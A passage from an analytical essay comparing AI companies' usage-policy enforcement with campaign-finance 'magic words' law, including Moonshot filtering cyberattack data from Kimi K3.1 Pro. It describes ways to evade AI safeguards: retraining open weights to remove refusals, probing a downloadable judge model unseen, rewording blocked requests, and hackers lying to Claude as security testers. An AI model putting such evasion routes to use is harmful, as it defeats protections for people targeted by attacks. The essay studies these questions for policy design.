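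AI companies can also correct a rule much faster than governments can. Congress took 26 years to add a second test to the magic words. In the Liberty Global case, the Treasury issued a regulation to close the gap within about a year, but a judge threw it out in 2022 because the Treasury had skipped the required public comment. An AI company can change its policy in an afternoon without asking anyone. That speed helps against evasion but is harder on people who rely on the policy, such as anyone who planned around Anthropic's ban on campaign targeting, which lasted 14 months.

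The number of decisions differs even more. Courts made fewer than 15 decisions in 14 years, while Anthropic issued 1.45 million bans in six months, or roughly 8,000 a day. Under Kaplow's analysis, a volume as large as Anthropic's favours rules, because applying a standard takes effort in every case. That argument is weaker when a model can apply a standard for a fraction of a cent. A company can now afford to assess what every message does, which no court or agency could have done with the ads of the 1990s.

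But the judge is then itself a model, and its mistakes differ from a court's. A judge who misreads an advertisement has to give reasons, and a higher court can correct the mistake for every later case. A model's verdict sets no precedent, and the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. Users can also submit case after case and see how it rules. If anyone can download the judging model, they can do this without the company seeing. The company may also believe it has adopted a functional test when its model is reacting to the wording.

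### Downloadable models

Classifiers, account bans and identity checks do little once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Refusal training comes with the weights, but users can retrain the model to remove it.

The developer can still limit what the model can do. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). Moonshot removed data related to cyberattacks from the text and practice tasks used to train the model, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The company said it didn't want to release weights that would extend the limits of what attackers can do.

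In the model's terms, this reduces the gain from evasion instead of making evasion harder. No rewording can extract a skill the AI never learned, no matter who asks or how often.

The effect was modest, however. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the score fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, and the filtered model is still far better at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised the company's frankness but noted that outsiders could not check the figures at the time, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights, which it had promised by November 4.

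Filtering has other limits. Someone with the weights and enough money can train the model on the material that Moonshot left out. The skills that help a programmer find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it, so a developer can't remove everything useful to attackers without losing much of what is useful to programmers. Filtering also wouldn't do much about political deception, because a model that can write a good letter can also write a fake one.

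### The objection that advertisers obeyed the law

Somebody could object that the comparison is unfair to the advertisers. The Supreme Court told them in 1976 which words the law covered, and they used other words. The hackers lied to Claude about being security testers so they could break into other people's computers. On this view, the advertisers complied with a rule and the hackers broke one, so neither group's behaviour is a guide to the other's.

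This is right as a moral point but matters less as a prediction. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" to gain an unintended advantage, so their model does not assume wrongdoing. It predicts that people will drop a feature that is easy to drop, whether or not they are entitled to. *Gregory* shows how much lawfulness can depend on the test, since the taxpayer had carried out a reorganization under a literal reading of the statute but not under a functional one.

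The objection is right that the cases differ in who tries to evade the rule. Issue ads that left out the magic words were legal, so reputable organisations ran them openly and on a huge scale. Most people don't want to deceive an AI company, because doing so breaks its terms and can lead to prosecution. Those who do are likely to be fewer and more determined, which makes the 1990s a poor guide to how common evasion will be. They also hide, so an AI company can count only the violations it recognises, whereas researchers could count issue ads because they aired on television.

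The two cases also call for different responses. When people stay within a rule as written, the fair remedy is to change the rule for the future, as Congress did in 2002. When somebody lies about who they are, a company can reasonably close the account without changing anything else.

Many people who reword a request are more like the advertisers than the hackers. A nurse whose question about overdoses is refused may ask it again in blander terms, and Anthropic suggests editing a blocked message. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* cites an argument that adapting to a test can be a legitimate way for people to have some control over decisions about them. If a company treated every reworded request as attempted evasion, it would punish some users whose requests its classifiers had wrongly blocked.
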